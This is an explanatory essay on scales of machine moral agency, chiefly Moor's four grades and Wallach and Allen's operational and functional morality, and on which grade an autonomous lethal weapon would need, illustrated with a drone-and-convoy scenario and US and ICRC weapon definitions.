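# Degrees of Moral Agency in Machines, and Which Degree a Lethal Weapon Would Need

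## Moral agency, autonomous weapons and the question of grades

Moral agency is the capacity to do right or wrong as one's own act, and so to be fairly praised or blamed for it. Philosophers long held that adult humans were almost the only moral agents. Over the past few decades, researchers in machine ethics, which studies whether machines could take moral considerations into account, have argued that moral agency comes in degrees. They have drawn up scales of these degrees, or grades, running from devices that merely happen to help or harm people to something that judges and answers for its acts as an adult does.

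The scales matter because armed forces already own weapons that can pick out and attack a target without anyone confirming the shot. Some engineers want to build moral rules into such weapons, while some philosophers think no machine below the top grade should ever choose to kill.

### Moral agents and moral patients

A moral agent is something whose actions can be judged right or wrong as its own. Accounts differ on what this requires. On the standard account, the agent must have mental states such as beliefs and desires, act on reasons, control what it does, and be able to answer for its actions by explaining them, defending them or accepting blame.

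Suppose a pilot sees a hospital ward next to her target and turns away. On a theory of action that goes back to David Hume, her reason consists of a belief that the people inside would die and an attitude in favour of their living. If the bomb had jammed, the same people would have survived, but nobody would give the bomb any credit. If she drops it, we can ask her why, which there is no point in asking a bomb. Her answer might excuse her, for example if smoke hid the building, or it might make things worse.

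A moral patient is something that can be wronged, so others owe it moral consideration. Most adults are both agents and patients. A newborn is only a patient, because it can be wronged but cannot do wrong. No living thing is an obvious example of the reverse, an agent that cannot be wronged, but a machine with moral capacities and no feelings might be one. Some philosophers go further and argue that agency doesn't require mental states, and much of the disagreement over weapons stems from that dispute.

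### What makes a weapon autonomous

The word "autonomous" causes confusion because philosophers and roboticists use it differently, as Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, explained in a paper for the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017). To a philosopher, autonomy involves moral agency and free will. Arkin wrote that no robot had these, and he did not expect any to have them for quite some time. To a roboticist, autonomy means only that people have delegated some decisions to a machine they programmed beforehand. The machine still gets its mission from a commander, as a soldier does. A weapon can therefore be autonomous in the roboticist's sense without having any moral agency.

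Governments use the engineer's sense. The main American text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. The definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop, provided they need no further input to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, although it may track them and time the shot by itself.

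The difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be small. A weapon that an operator sends against a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, because the formation counts as a specific group. If the operator instead tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous, because a model is not a specific group and the operator has left open which tanks the weapon will hit.

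The US Department of Defense requires that autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, although people often say it does. The department's glossary does not define "appropriate", and the phrase does not rule out a commander exercising that judgment only once, before launch. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon meant to kill people before formal development and again before fielding. The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only those used against equipment, mostly in defence.

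In a 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors trigger a strike whenever what they detect fits a generalised description of a target. That person does not choose the specific target and may not know exactly when or where the strike will come. This definition arguably includes landmines, whereas the American department excluded mines from its directive. Otherwise the two definitions largely overlap.

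Neither definition depends on whether or how the weapon reasons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the American categories rest mainly on the operator's role, not on the sophistication of the technology. A crude device that fires at any large heat source could be an autonomous weapon, and so could a machine that weighs civilian lives against military gain. The official category therefore doesn't indicate a weapon's grade of moral agency.

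The American wording may change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a wider definition that would count the software that selects targets and times the strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would suit a discussion of moral grades, since any moral capacity would be in the software and not in the airframe. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that an update would be enough, but complains that nobody can agree on what the term means. The previous revision, in 2023, changed little. The department dropped the word "human" before "operator", but, as Human Rights Watch (2023)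 noted, it also defined an operator as a person.

### The law that governs an attack

People must comply with the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, whatever weapon they use. Its core is the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which 196 states have joined, and their later protocols. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues reduce the law to four principles: military necessity, humanity, proportionality and distinction.

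Military necessity requires force to serve some military advantage. It does not permit anything the other rules forbid. The principle of humanity prohibits weapons and methods that cause unnecessary suffering.

Distinction is the duty to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Appearance does not always show who may be attacked, because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. The law also forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, "out of the fight", which covers prisoners, people who clearly show that they are surrendering, and people too wounded or sick to defend themselves. A soldier can therefore stop being a lawful target within a minute, although a wounded soldier who keeps shooting remains one.

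Under the First Additional Protocol of 1977, an attack is disproportionate if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Arkin and colleagues instead describe proportionality as avoiding more force than the military objective needs. A single small bomb may be the least force that would destroy a parked truck, but it can still be disproportionate if it would also kill a family. Heavy fire on a large enemy unit in an empty desert raises no problem of proportionality under the treaty rule. The civilian harm and the military advantage are both forecasts, and the treaty puts no number on "excessive".

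The same protocol requires attackers to take feasible precautions: verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Soldiers also receive rules of engagement, which are orders for a particular operation about when and where they may use force. These orders can be stricter than the law, but they cannot permit what the law forbids.

### The convoy case

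Arkin and colleagues illustrate their work with a scenario from a 2009 book by Arkin. The scenario is concrete enough to show what the lethal decision involves.

An armed drone is flying a predetermined path, with no human pilot making the decisions. Its commanders have authorised it to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys of enemy vehicles, and enemy tanks, but only inside kill zones they marked out for this mission. In the second zone, it detects a convoy and identifies it as the enemy's. A regional hospital is a short distance to the west, and an apartment building that may be full of people is to the north. A lone taxi, clearly recognisable, is stationary directly to the south. The drone's control software now moves to attack.

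Under the American definition this is an autonomous weapon. The commanders authorised a class of target, small enemy convoys, and nobody selected this one. Before the drone fires, someone or something has to settle at least the following:

1. Is the convoy inside the zone?
2. Are all the vehicles military, or is there an ambulance or a civilian truck among them?
3. Is anyone in the convoy surrendering or too badly wounded to fight?
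4. How many people are in the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi, and how many of them would the weapon reach?
5. What would destroying the convoy achieve?
6. Would the expected civilian harm be excessive compared with that gain?
7. Would a smaller weapon, another angle of approach or a few minutes' wait spare people at little military cost?
8. If the attack is lawful, is it still one that ought to go ahead?

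These questions call for very different abilities. A simple navigation system can check the convoy's location by comparing coordinates. Telling a tank from an ambulance is a harder problem of recognition, but it still has a right answer that testers can check. Recognising surrender is harder still, because it depends on what people mean by their actions. Crews who have climbed out of their vehicles might be giving up, or they might be fixing a tyre. The number of people in the apartment building is an estimate, and the scenario's only information about it is the word "potentially".

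Better sensors would help with all of that, but they would not settle the sixth question. Suppose the drone had perfect information, and the strike would destroy two fuel trucks, kill nine soldiers and the taxi driver, and leave everyone in the two buildings unharmed. Two experienced and decent commanders might still disagree about whether the driver's death is excessive. In the UNODA paper, Arkin lists several reasons why ethical rules are hard to turn into software, and this case has all of them. The rules are abstract, their terms are imprecise, the actions they recommend can be as vague as the rules themselves, and they can conflict with each other.

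The eighth question goes beyond the law. Arkin and colleagues name four considerations that might lead a soldier to hold back from a lawful attack. The first is honour. The second is the effect on the population after the war, when relatives of the dead may take up arms. The third is dilemmas of conscience in which every option is bad, such as facing child soldiers who are shooting. The fourth is double intention, a principle from the political theorist Michael Walzer, which requires an attacker to intend to spare civilians, as well as not intending to kill them, and to accept some sacrifice to do so. In the convoy case, that could mean risking the drone by flying it lower for a better look at the taxi.

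Holding fire whenever there is doubt may be right for a single strike, but as a general policy it would make the drone useless. The Department of Defense says that reducing failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The drone could instead refer the decision to an operator. The department requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its commander's intentions to either break it off or get further input from an operator. But the radio link may be down, and Arkin gives the loss of communications as one reason armies want autonomous weapons.

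### Which grade, if any

If moral agency comes in grades, which grade must a machine reach before it may make the lethal decision? The best-known scale, by the philosopher James Moor, has four grades. A drone with only a map of forbidden areas would rank low on it. A drone whose software represented the rules of war and worked out what they required in the convoy case would rank higher. Neither would understand what a death is or be able to answer for one. Whether that disqualifies them depends partly on what we want from whoever makes the decision. A mindless machine with a good record might do if we want as few wrongful deaths as possible, but a good record is not enough if we think the people in the taxi and the convoy are owed a decision by someone who grasps what is at stake.

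Moral agency may also be the wrong thing to ask of a weapon. With an artillery shell, we ask whether it lands where the gunner aimed it and whether the gunner should have fired. The Department of Defense takes roughly this view. It requires the people who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, and it requires the weapon to function as they anticipated. On this view, people make all the moral judgments, and the weapon only has to be reliable.

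How well this works for the convoy depends on when people made the judgment. A commander who drew the second kill zone from a map could have known about the hospital and the apartment building. Perhaps she decided that attacking any small enemy convoy there was worth the risk to those buildings. If so, the drone is carrying out a human judgment, and the comparison with the shell is fair. But she could not have known about the taxi. Either her earlier decision covers whatever is parked in the zone that day, or the machine weighs the risk to the taxi, or nobody does. Longer flights and larger zones produce more cases like the taxi and make it harder to say that the commander has already decided them.

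## Moor's four grades of ethical agent

Many writers on machine ethics use James Moor's terms for the different things a machine could contribute to a decision like the one about the taxi. Moor, of Dartmouth College, introduced his four-grade scale in a 2006 paper, *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) sets it out again with more examples. The scale covers software without a body as well as robots.

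### The four grades

The lowest grade is the ethical-impact agent, which is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's first example is a computerised watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. His second is the robot camel jockey in Qatar. Camel owners in the Gulf used to have small children ride in races because camels run faster under a light rider. A University of Oxford case study (2017) reports that many of these children worked in slavery or something close to it, and quotes a claim that every robot jockey meant one Sudanese boy freed and sent home. The robot's moral importance lies entirely in sparing children from riding, though it has no information about them.

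Almost any machine reaches this grade. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, give the example of a plain kettle, which can burn your hand, and remark that "agent" is an odd word for something that doesn't act.

An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually to do with safety or security. Aircraft have devices that warn the pilot of nearby ground or a possible collision with another plane. A cash machine has to pay out the right amount, so it checks that the money is in the account, and it often limits daily withdrawals. Moor describes these as designed reflexes and as a kind of built-in virtue that comes from programming and hardware, whereas a person's virtue would come from habit. The cash machine does what an honest bank clerk would do without having any internal representation of honesty. Formosa and Ryan's kettle would move up to this grade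 if its maker added a circuit-breaker that cut the power whenever the current ran too high.

An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethically relevant information in a variety of situations and work out what should be done. When principles conflict, it can find a resolution that fits the facts. Suppose a customer needs more cash than her daily limit allows to pay for an urgent operation. An ordinary cash machine would refuse. An explicit agent would recognize that a limit meant to protect her was now putting her in danger, and would weigh that protection against the danger. Moor wrote that such an agent acts *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it, which echoes Immanuel Kant's distinction between acting out of duty and merely happening to comply with it. Moor's own examples come from fiction, chiefly Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act, the first of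 which forbids them to injure a human being.

The top grade is the full ethical agent, which makes ethical judgments about a wide range of situations and can often justify them. It also has the features we usually attribute to ourselves: consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have mental states about something). The standard example is a normal adult human. Moor called the question of whether a robot could ever become a full ethical agent "wonderfully speculative" and thought machine ethics could proceed without an answer.

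### Machines with built-in vices

In Moor's labels, "ethical" means roughly "having to do with ethics", so a machine's grade does not guarantee that it behaves well. Moor described unethical agents at both of the lower grades.

The first is a program with the millennium bug. Its programmers stored only the last two digits of each year, so it treats 2001 as earlier than 1999. Moor named it the Goodman agent after Nelson Goodman, a philosopher known for a puzzle about a colour word whose meaning depends on a date. Until the end of 1999 the program compares dates correctly and counts as an ethical-impact agent. From then on it is an unethical one, although nobody has altered its code. Similarly, an armed drone with a map of protected buildings might do no wrong until a clinic opens in a building the map shows as an empty warehouse.

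The second is the spam zombie, a personal computer infected with a virus that makes it send junk mail to many victims. It is an implicit unethical agent because somebody designed the harm into it.

Moor's 2007 paper contains no unethical counterpart for the upper two grades. One is easy to supply for the top grade, since adult humans often do wrong. The explicit grade is harder because Moor's definition already requires success: the agent makes "sensitive determinations" and its resolutions fit the facts. A weapon could recognise civilians accurately, represent the rules protecting them, and use all of this to find the target that would hurt them most. It would process ethical information very well, but the definition does not settle whether it is an explicit agent with bad aims or not an explicit agent at all. Anyone who proposes the explicit grade as a requirement for weapons would have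 to add that the machine's conclusions must also be good.

### One scale or several

We identify an ethical-impact agent by its effects, an implicit agent by what its designers built in, and an explicit agent by how it reaches its decisions. The test for a full agent is partly metaphysical, since it concerns what sort of being the thing is.

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, object that the word "ethical" changes its meaning from grade to grade. At the lowest grade it means that a machine can harm or benefit people. At the implicit grade it means little more than that the machine is safe and reliable. They see no reason to call a cash machine ethical for doing what its makers programmed it to do, and they compare doing so to children calling a favourite doll "good". At the explicit grade the word refers to rules that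 the machine represents, but in their view the machine is still only following an algorithm.

Moor's grades use different tests, but they would still form one scale if everything that passed a higher test also passed the lower ones. They come close to this. An explicit agent that acts on its conclusions will affect people, so it will also be an ethical-impact agent, and a full agent can do what an explicit agent does. But the order fails in two places. Engineers could build a weapon that reasons about proportionality but has no fixed limits on where it can fire, making it an explicit agent but not an implicit one. Consciousness can also occur without moral reasoning. Many animals probably feel pain, but we don't expect them to resolve conflicts between principles.

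Moor conceded part of this, writing that a single agent could be more than one type. The convoy drone might have a hard-wired map of its kill zones and also software that weighs civilian harm inside them. It would then be an implicit agent in where it fires and an explicit one in whom it endangers, so its grade would depend on which decision was being assessed.

The distances between the grades also differ. In *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, describes the step from impact to implicit agents as fairly small and the step to explicit agents as much bigger. He sees a "huge gulf" between explicit and full agents, because a full agent would almost certainly need something close to human intelligence. He thinks engineers have begun to reach the explicit grade, but warns against concluding that full agents will follow soon.

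### Where implicit ends and explicit begins

For weapons, the most important boundary is between implicit and explicit agents, and Moor admitted that the difference may sometimes be one of degree. A cockpit alarm that sounds when the plane is near the ground is plainly an implicit agent. Its designers might add a rule that keeps it quiet during a normal landing, then another for mountain airports, then a way to rank the rules when they conflict. It is hard to say which addition would make the alarm an explicit agent.

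Moor's summary of the scale adds to the difficulty, because it requires only that an explicit agent have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them. This fits Moor's reliance on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting a complicated thing's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. People say that a word processor changes a spelling because it "believes" the word is wrong, and this helps them predict what it will do whether or not it believes anything. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) is stricter. It requires an explicit agent to represent ethics explicitly and act on that knowledge, so behaving as if it did would not be enough.

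Formosa and Ryan accept that some cases are unclear and divide the explicit grade by breadth. Some explicit agents handle moral problems in a single domain, such as war or medicine, and others could handle almost any. Their very simple example of a narrow agent is a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash. It counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, on the principle that this maximises happiness. They think engineers could build a crude version today, whether or not it should be built.

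Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, try to make Moor's distinction more precise. They object that it sorts machines by how they reason, which a regulator often cannot see from outside, and that it never clearly defines "ethical". They therefore take "ethical" to refer to a definite set of expectations that people have of the machine, and they say that an agent meets an expectation implicitly if it "lacks the ability to violate it". For example, a toaster that electrocutes someone has malfunctioned rather than attempted murder.

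An explicit agent relies on its own decisions to meet the expectation, so it can fail without being broken. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues set two conditions. First, observers must have a theory of which actions are ethical that partly predicts what the machine will do, and predicts it better than any other known theory. Second, nobody can guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those actions. Their example is a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and a staircase. If the robot cannot reason about toddlers, it should carry a label saying so, and people should supervise it. If it pushes the child, any blame belongs to people such as the developers or the parents. A cleverer robot might generally avoid pushing children because it considers the consequences. If it pushed one anyway, we could ask whether it had a good excuse.

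In the formal version, *A* is the set of actions open to a machine at one moment. *Gβ* is the set of actions that are permitted according to people's expectations, and *Gα* is the set that the machine treats as permitted. *C* is the set of actions that the manufacturer promised the machine would never do, so doing any of them would show it to be defective. No action in *Gβ* counts as a defect, so *C* and *Gβ* share no members.

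A machine is implicitly ethical at that moment if:

- it treats as permitted only actions that really are permitted (*Gα* ⊆ *Gβ*);
- every action it does not permit would be a defect (*A* \ *Gα* = *C*);
- all the actions it permits are ethically equivalent, so it never has to tell better from worse.

It is explicitly ethical if:

- whenever it permits an action, it also permits every ethically equivalent one;
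- it never treats a permitted action and a forbidden one as equivalent;
- it could do at least one thing that is forbidden but would not be a defect ((*A* \ *Gβ*) \ *C* ≠ ∅).

No machine can satisfy both definitions, because every forbidden action of an implicitly ethical machine lies outside *Gα* and is therefore a defect, while an explicitly ethical machine has at least one forbidden action that is not a defect. Moor's matter of degree thus becomes a sharp distinction, but only for one set of expectations at one moment. The same machine can still be implicitly ethical with regard to one norm and explicitly ethical with regard to another.

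Two imaginary drones show how the criterion works for weapons. The first has a switch that disconnects the firing circuit whenever the drone is aiming outside a marked zone. This drone implicitly meets the norm "never fire outside the zone". If it ever fired outside the zone, investigators would look for a faulty switch or a corrupted map. A second norm says that the drone must not cause excessive civilian harm. If a strike on a convoy inside the zone would cause such harm, the switch would still allow it. The drone can break this norm while working perfectly, so it does not meet the norm implicitly. It doesn't meet it explicitly either, because it doesn't sort its options by civilian harm. Calling this weapon an implicit ethical agent is therefore incomplete unless the norm is specified, and it would be false for the norm against excessive civilian harm, which protects the taxi driver.

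The second drone has no switch. Its software treats the boundary as one consideration among several, though so far it has never fired outside the zone. If a rocket launcher just outside the zone is about to fire on a village, the drone can shoot, and whether it does depends on how it weighs the boundary against the villagers' safety. The drone is an explicit agent if it can distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones and its makers cannot guarantee the outcome.

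Suppose the makers then analyse the software and prove that the drone will never shoot across the line. The drone can no longer be an explicit ethical agent with regard to the boundary, even though its software hasn't changed. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues accept this result for the floor cleaner, which they class as implicit if someone can map out everything it might do and show that it never pushes the toddler.

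This seems to confuse being unable to do something with being certain not to do it. A soldier who would never shoot a prisoner is predictable on that point, but she still holds back for a reason. Moor's examples suggest the same. Robby, the robot in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, cannot kill a human even when ordered to, and Moor presents him as acting in the light of ethical laws. By the 2018 criterion, however, Robby meets the norm against killing only implicitly, much as a toaster meets the norm against electrocution.

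Researchers using the two approaches also disagree about real military software, Arkin's ethical governor, which checks a weapon's proposed attacks against encoded rules. Formosa and Ryan treat it as an early explicit agent, limited to war, while Dyrkolbotn and colleagues list an unmanned vehicle fitted with it as an implicit agent. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would presumably say the same of the car that counts pedestrians, since they hold that merely calculating the best outcome from a table of numbers is not ethical reasoning.

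The criterion is a good guide to what an inspector can promise, even if it is a doubtful account of moral reasoning. An inspector can promise that an implicit agent will never behave in certain ways, and ordinary product liability applies if it does. For an explicit agent, an inspector can promise only that the machine will always take certain considerations into account. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think courts would then need something like a standard of due care for the machine's own conduct, which existing law on civil wrongs does not provide. An explicit agent would also be awkward for an army, because the US Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to function as the people using them anticipated, and by this criterion a weapon is explicit only where those people cannot be sure what it will do.

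### Why Moor aimed for the explicit grade

Moor thought that researchers should try to build explicit agents. Full agents were too ambitious a goal for the time being, and aiming for implicit agents was being "content with too little". Explicit agents would be sophisticated enough to matter in practice but not so sophisticated that they might never exist. Moor's example was disaster relief. The human effort in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina went badly, and a machine that could track large amounts of information might have decided whom to help first and distributed help more competently and fairly. Moor also expected philosophers to benefit, because programming an abstract theory forces people to be clear about what it requires.

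In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a 2009 restatement, Moor also gave a military reason why robot ethics could not be avoided: armies were making more use of drones and "battle bots" around civilians. This does not imply that such machines should decide whom to kill. Moor held that people could have good reason not to let a machine make a decision even if it was competent to do so.

In the 2006 paper, Moor answered an objection he called the bright-line argument. Its first form is that only full ethical agents count as ethical agents. Its second is that no machine can become a full ethical agent, because no machine can have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor replied that neither rules out machine ethics. If the second is true, machines might still reach the explicit grade. If the first is true as well, no machine will ever count as an ethical agent, but engineers will still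 have to decide how machines behave, including what a drone does when it detects a taxi.

Moor's answer about consciousness compares ethics to chess. A chess computer is not conscious, but it plays chess because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well. Moor suggested that ethics might work the same way. Sison and Redín reply that the two activities differ in kind. The aim of chess is to win, which is separate from the player and confined to the board, whereas on their Aristotelian view the aim of ethics is to be a good person in every part of life. This may not trouble Moor much, since he never claimed that an explicit agent would be a good person. Sison and Redín also point out that the options in chess are limited and far easier to represent than real-world ethical options. Chess players also agree on who won, whereas commanders can disagree about the convoy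 even when they have all the facts, so "processes the information well" has no agreed meaning there. Moor knew that the standards were fuzzy and would have judged a machine largely by the justifications it gave.

Moor asked why anyone thinks ethics requires free will. One common answer is that people are weak and selfish and must freely overcome their temptations. A robot need not have temptations, and Moor wondered why robots could not be "more like angels than us". That addresses temptation, but people also care about free will because it seems unfair to blame someone who could not have acted differently. Moor treated responsibility separately, proposing that we hold a robot causally responsible and repair it so it does better next time. After a wrongful strike on the convoy, the taxi driver's family would hear that the fault had been fixed and would have to look for someone to blame among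 the people who built and launched the drone.

Moor considered the lack of common sense the most serious objection, since in 2007 computers worked poorly outside well-defined settings. Language models have weakened that objection a good deal. The lack of empathy worried Moor less, because a robot without feelings might still have a theory of what people need and learn which signs to watch for.

Moor left consciousness in the definition of the top grade and argued only that a machine could do useful ethical work without it. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, goes further, arguing that something without any inner experience could be a moral agent in a demanding sense, able to act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Moral agency seems to require acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and understanding why things are wrong,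 and Semler argues that none of these four capacities requires consciousness. Pain is the hardest case, because an unconscious agent would not know how it feels. The agent could still know that people want to avoid pain and that causing it is bad, and Semler thinks that is enough to know one's obligations. Semler concedes that the argument is partly speculative, since nothing yet exists that has moral understanding without any consciousness.

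If Semler is right, Moor's top grade combines features that a machine could have separately. A machine could understand and answer for what it did but feel nothing, and it would fall below that grade. Formosa and Ryan reach a similar conclusion starting from the grade below, with an explicit agent so general that it functions just like a full one. A rule that only full ethical agents may decide to kill would exclude such a machine, and anyone defending the rule would have to explain what feeling adds to the decision.

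### Moor's scale and the EU AI Act

Moor devised the scale when there was little AI regulation. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, a paper in a Polish defence journal, argues that lawmakers should keep the scale but add to it now that the European Union has its AI Act, a law that imposes stricter duties on systems that pose greater risks. The scale still separates passive devices from machines that make decisions, and Czyszczoń classes most current AI as implicit, because its good behaviour comes from safety limits that engineers built in.

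Czyszczoń finds that Moor's grades leave out the machine's relation to the people around it. They describe a machine on its own, but developers, users and the organisations that deploy it share responsibility for it. How they share that responsibility can change while the grade stays the same. If a commander doubles the size of the convoy drone's kill zone, the drone's software and grade don't change, but the commander has left far more to the drone. Czyszczoń worries about such shifts because they can create responsibility gaps, where harm occurs and nobody is clearly answerable for it.

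The proposed remedy is to also rate each system on complexity, autonomy and predictability. Each rating corresponds to a kind of duty in the AI Act. More complex systems need more risk management, more autonomous ones need more human oversight, and less predictable ones need records and explanations that let people trace what happened. The ratings would separate cases that Moor's scale groups together. A cash machine with a withdrawal limit and a drone with a marked zone are both implicit agents, but the drone acts with far more autonomy and in far less predictable surroundings.

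Czyszczoń has not worked out how much autonomy or unpredictability should trigger a duty, and says this needs further work with computer scientists and risk specialists. A bigger obstacle for weapons is that the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, although Czyszczoń names autonomous weapons among the systems that need the strictest oversight. The three ratings might still help an army decide how closely to watch a weapon, but the Act would not require it to use them.

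## Operational and functional morality

Czyszczoń wanted to add autonomy to Moor's grades, but another scale already included it. In *Moral machines*, Wallach and Allen (2009) rate a machine on its autonomy and its sensitivity to moral considerations. A machine that is low on both has operational morality. One that was high on both would be a full moral agent, like an adult human, and functional morality is the large area in between.

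### Autonomy and sensitivity

Autonomy here means roughly what roboticists mean by it. In the 2010 interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen says machines gain autonomy when they work in more open surroundings, with less human oversight and more options to choose from.

Sensitivity is the ability to pick out what matters morally in a situation. Wallach (2013), in *Engineering for Responsibility*, treats this as a framing problem, separate from programming moral norms. A machine has to recognise that it is in an ethically significant situation, tell the essential information from the rest, and judge whether it knows enough to act. In the convoy case, the drone's sensors might correctly register the taxi as a stationary warm object about four metres long, while its software treated the taxi as background.

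A gun with a childproof catch rates low on both autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations. It makes no decisions and detects nothing about its surroundings, and any concern for children came from its designer. A system can also rate high on one and low on the other. A program that advises hospital staff on a patient's refusal of treatment might detect many moral considerations, but it takes no action itself. Its military equivalent would be software that tells an officer how many civilians are near a target but cannot fire the weapon.

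With operational morality, designers make the moral decisions in advance by foreseeing the situations the machine will meet and building in a response to each. With functional morality, the machine itself has some capacity to assess moral considerations and respond to them. Allen says the word "functional" was chosen to acknowledge that this capacity may fall short of human moral agency, and that the boundaries were never meant to be sharp. The scheme doesn't depend on machines having minds. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) say they disagree among themselves about whether a computer could have a mind, and they aim only for machines that act as if they were moral agents.

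### From the sea to a town

According to Wallach's *The Conscience Of The Machine*, a machine needs functional morality once its designers can no longer predict how it will behave with new inputs. Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) applied the idea to weapons in *Autonomous Military Robotics* and gave three reasons why prediction fails. Robots are becoming more autonomous. They encounter things their designers did not anticipate, because their surroundings are complex or because somebody uses them where they were not meant to go. The technology is also so complex that engineers cannot tell how it will respond. Allen and colleagues add that hundreds of engineers at different companies may work on one machine, so that nobody understands all of it.

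Operational morality is probably enough for a radar-guided gun that protects a warship from missiles. The gun fires at anything small and very fast that is heading for the ship, without waiting for a sailor to confirm. Its designers can list nearly everything that might cross its radar at sea, including missiles, friendly aircraft, airliners and birds. They set a minimum speed that excludes the birds and the airliners, program the gun to recognise friendly aircraft by their radio signals, and block the angles at which it would hit the ship's own mast. The gun can only fire or not fire, and its stray rounds fall into the water.

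Now suppose the army mounts the same gun on a truck and parks it in a town to protect a base from mortar shells and small drones. To catch the drones, technicians lower the minimum speed for targets. The gun may now fire at a hobbyist's drone filming a wedding, or at one carrying blood to a clinic. Its stray rounds come down on houses. Sometimes it would be best to let a shell land in an empty field, because shooting it down would endanger more people. The designers did not consider these situations because they don't arise at sea.

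The gun has become more autonomous in Allen's sense, although almost nothing about the machine has changed. Its surroundings are more open and no longer the ones its designers had in mind. Allen and colleagues use the phrase "bounded morality" for a machine that behaves inoffensively as long as each situation fits the constraints its designers predicted. The gun had bounded morality at sea but loses it in the town. Being in a place that calls for functional morality doesn't give the gun that capacity, which would require it to estimate where its rounds would fall and who was there, and compare that harm with the harm the shell would do.

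Peter Danielson, a philosopher who works on artificial morality, complained in his review of *Moral Machines* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* that stressing autonomy distracts from two older remedies, keeping machines away from people and letting people intervene. He points out that a lift is a kind of driverless train, but the choice of whom to run over never arises because the lift travels in a closed shaft. A commander could likewise keep the gun at sea or clear the ground beneath its line of fire. She could also have a soldier approve each burst, although a mortar shell leaves very little time for that.

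### The autopilot

Wallach and Allen credit an aircraft's autopilot with some functional morality, though on Moor's scale it is only an implicit ethical agent. An autopilot has considerable autonomy, since it can fly an airliner for hours through changing weather with little supervision, but it has almost no moral sensitivity. Engineers limited it to turns much gentler than the plane is capable of, which avoids frightening the passengers, but it doesn't monitor them. If someone on board had a spinal injury, the human pilot would have to find out and fly more carefully.

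Moor grades the autopilot by how it maintains the passengers' comfort. It does this by automatic reaction, so flying for ten hours instead of ten minutes would not change its grade. In Wallach and Allen's scheme, the autopilot's autonomy alone moves it out of the operational region.

That is odd, since a machine shouldn't count as more moral merely because people leave more to it. It also fits badly with what Wallach and Allen say elsewhere. Allen says that functional morality implies some built-in capacity for moral reasoning or decision-making, and Wallach equated it with explicit moral decision-making in a later talk at the Carnegie Council. By those definitions, the autopilot has no functional morality, and the two scales nearly agree. Wallach and Allen seem to use "functional morality" both for machines that have moral capacities and for machines autonomous enough to need them.

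Moor's scale has the opposite weakness. It puts the autopilot in the same grade as a kettle with a circuit-breaker, although hundreds of lives depend on the autopilot. A person setting a standard for weapons would do better to rate autonomy and sensitivity separately, as Wallach and Allen do, and ask how much sensitivity a weapon needs for the autonomy it has. The missile gun might need almost no sensitivity at sea and a good deal in the town, so a single required grade for all weapons would be too strict at sea or too lax in the town.

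### Weapons with high autonomy and low sensitivity

The dangerous machines are those with a lot of autonomy and little ethical sensitivity. Wallach and Allen call the software that runs today's autonomous systems "ethically blind". Allen and colleagues had earlier described driverless trains as ethically oblivious, but tracks limit where a train can go.

The gun in the town belongs here, and so does a convoy drone that has a map of its kill zones but cannot take the taxi into account. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) distinguishes autonomous munitions, platforms and operational systems, which raise different ethical problems. The distinction helps show how far into the region a weapon is. A missile that picks one ship out of a group in the last seconds of its flight can go wrong in few new ways. A drone that patrols a district for a day can go wrong in many more,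 and software that planned a whole battle and assigned the weapons could go wrong in the most. The danger would grow from each to the next even if all three recognised targets equally crudely.

Landmines are harder to classify. A mine can do only one thing, which suggests low autonomy, but nobody supervises it and anyone may walk past. It is still dangerous, so the number of things a machine can do seems to matter less than the openness of its surroundings and the lack of supervision.

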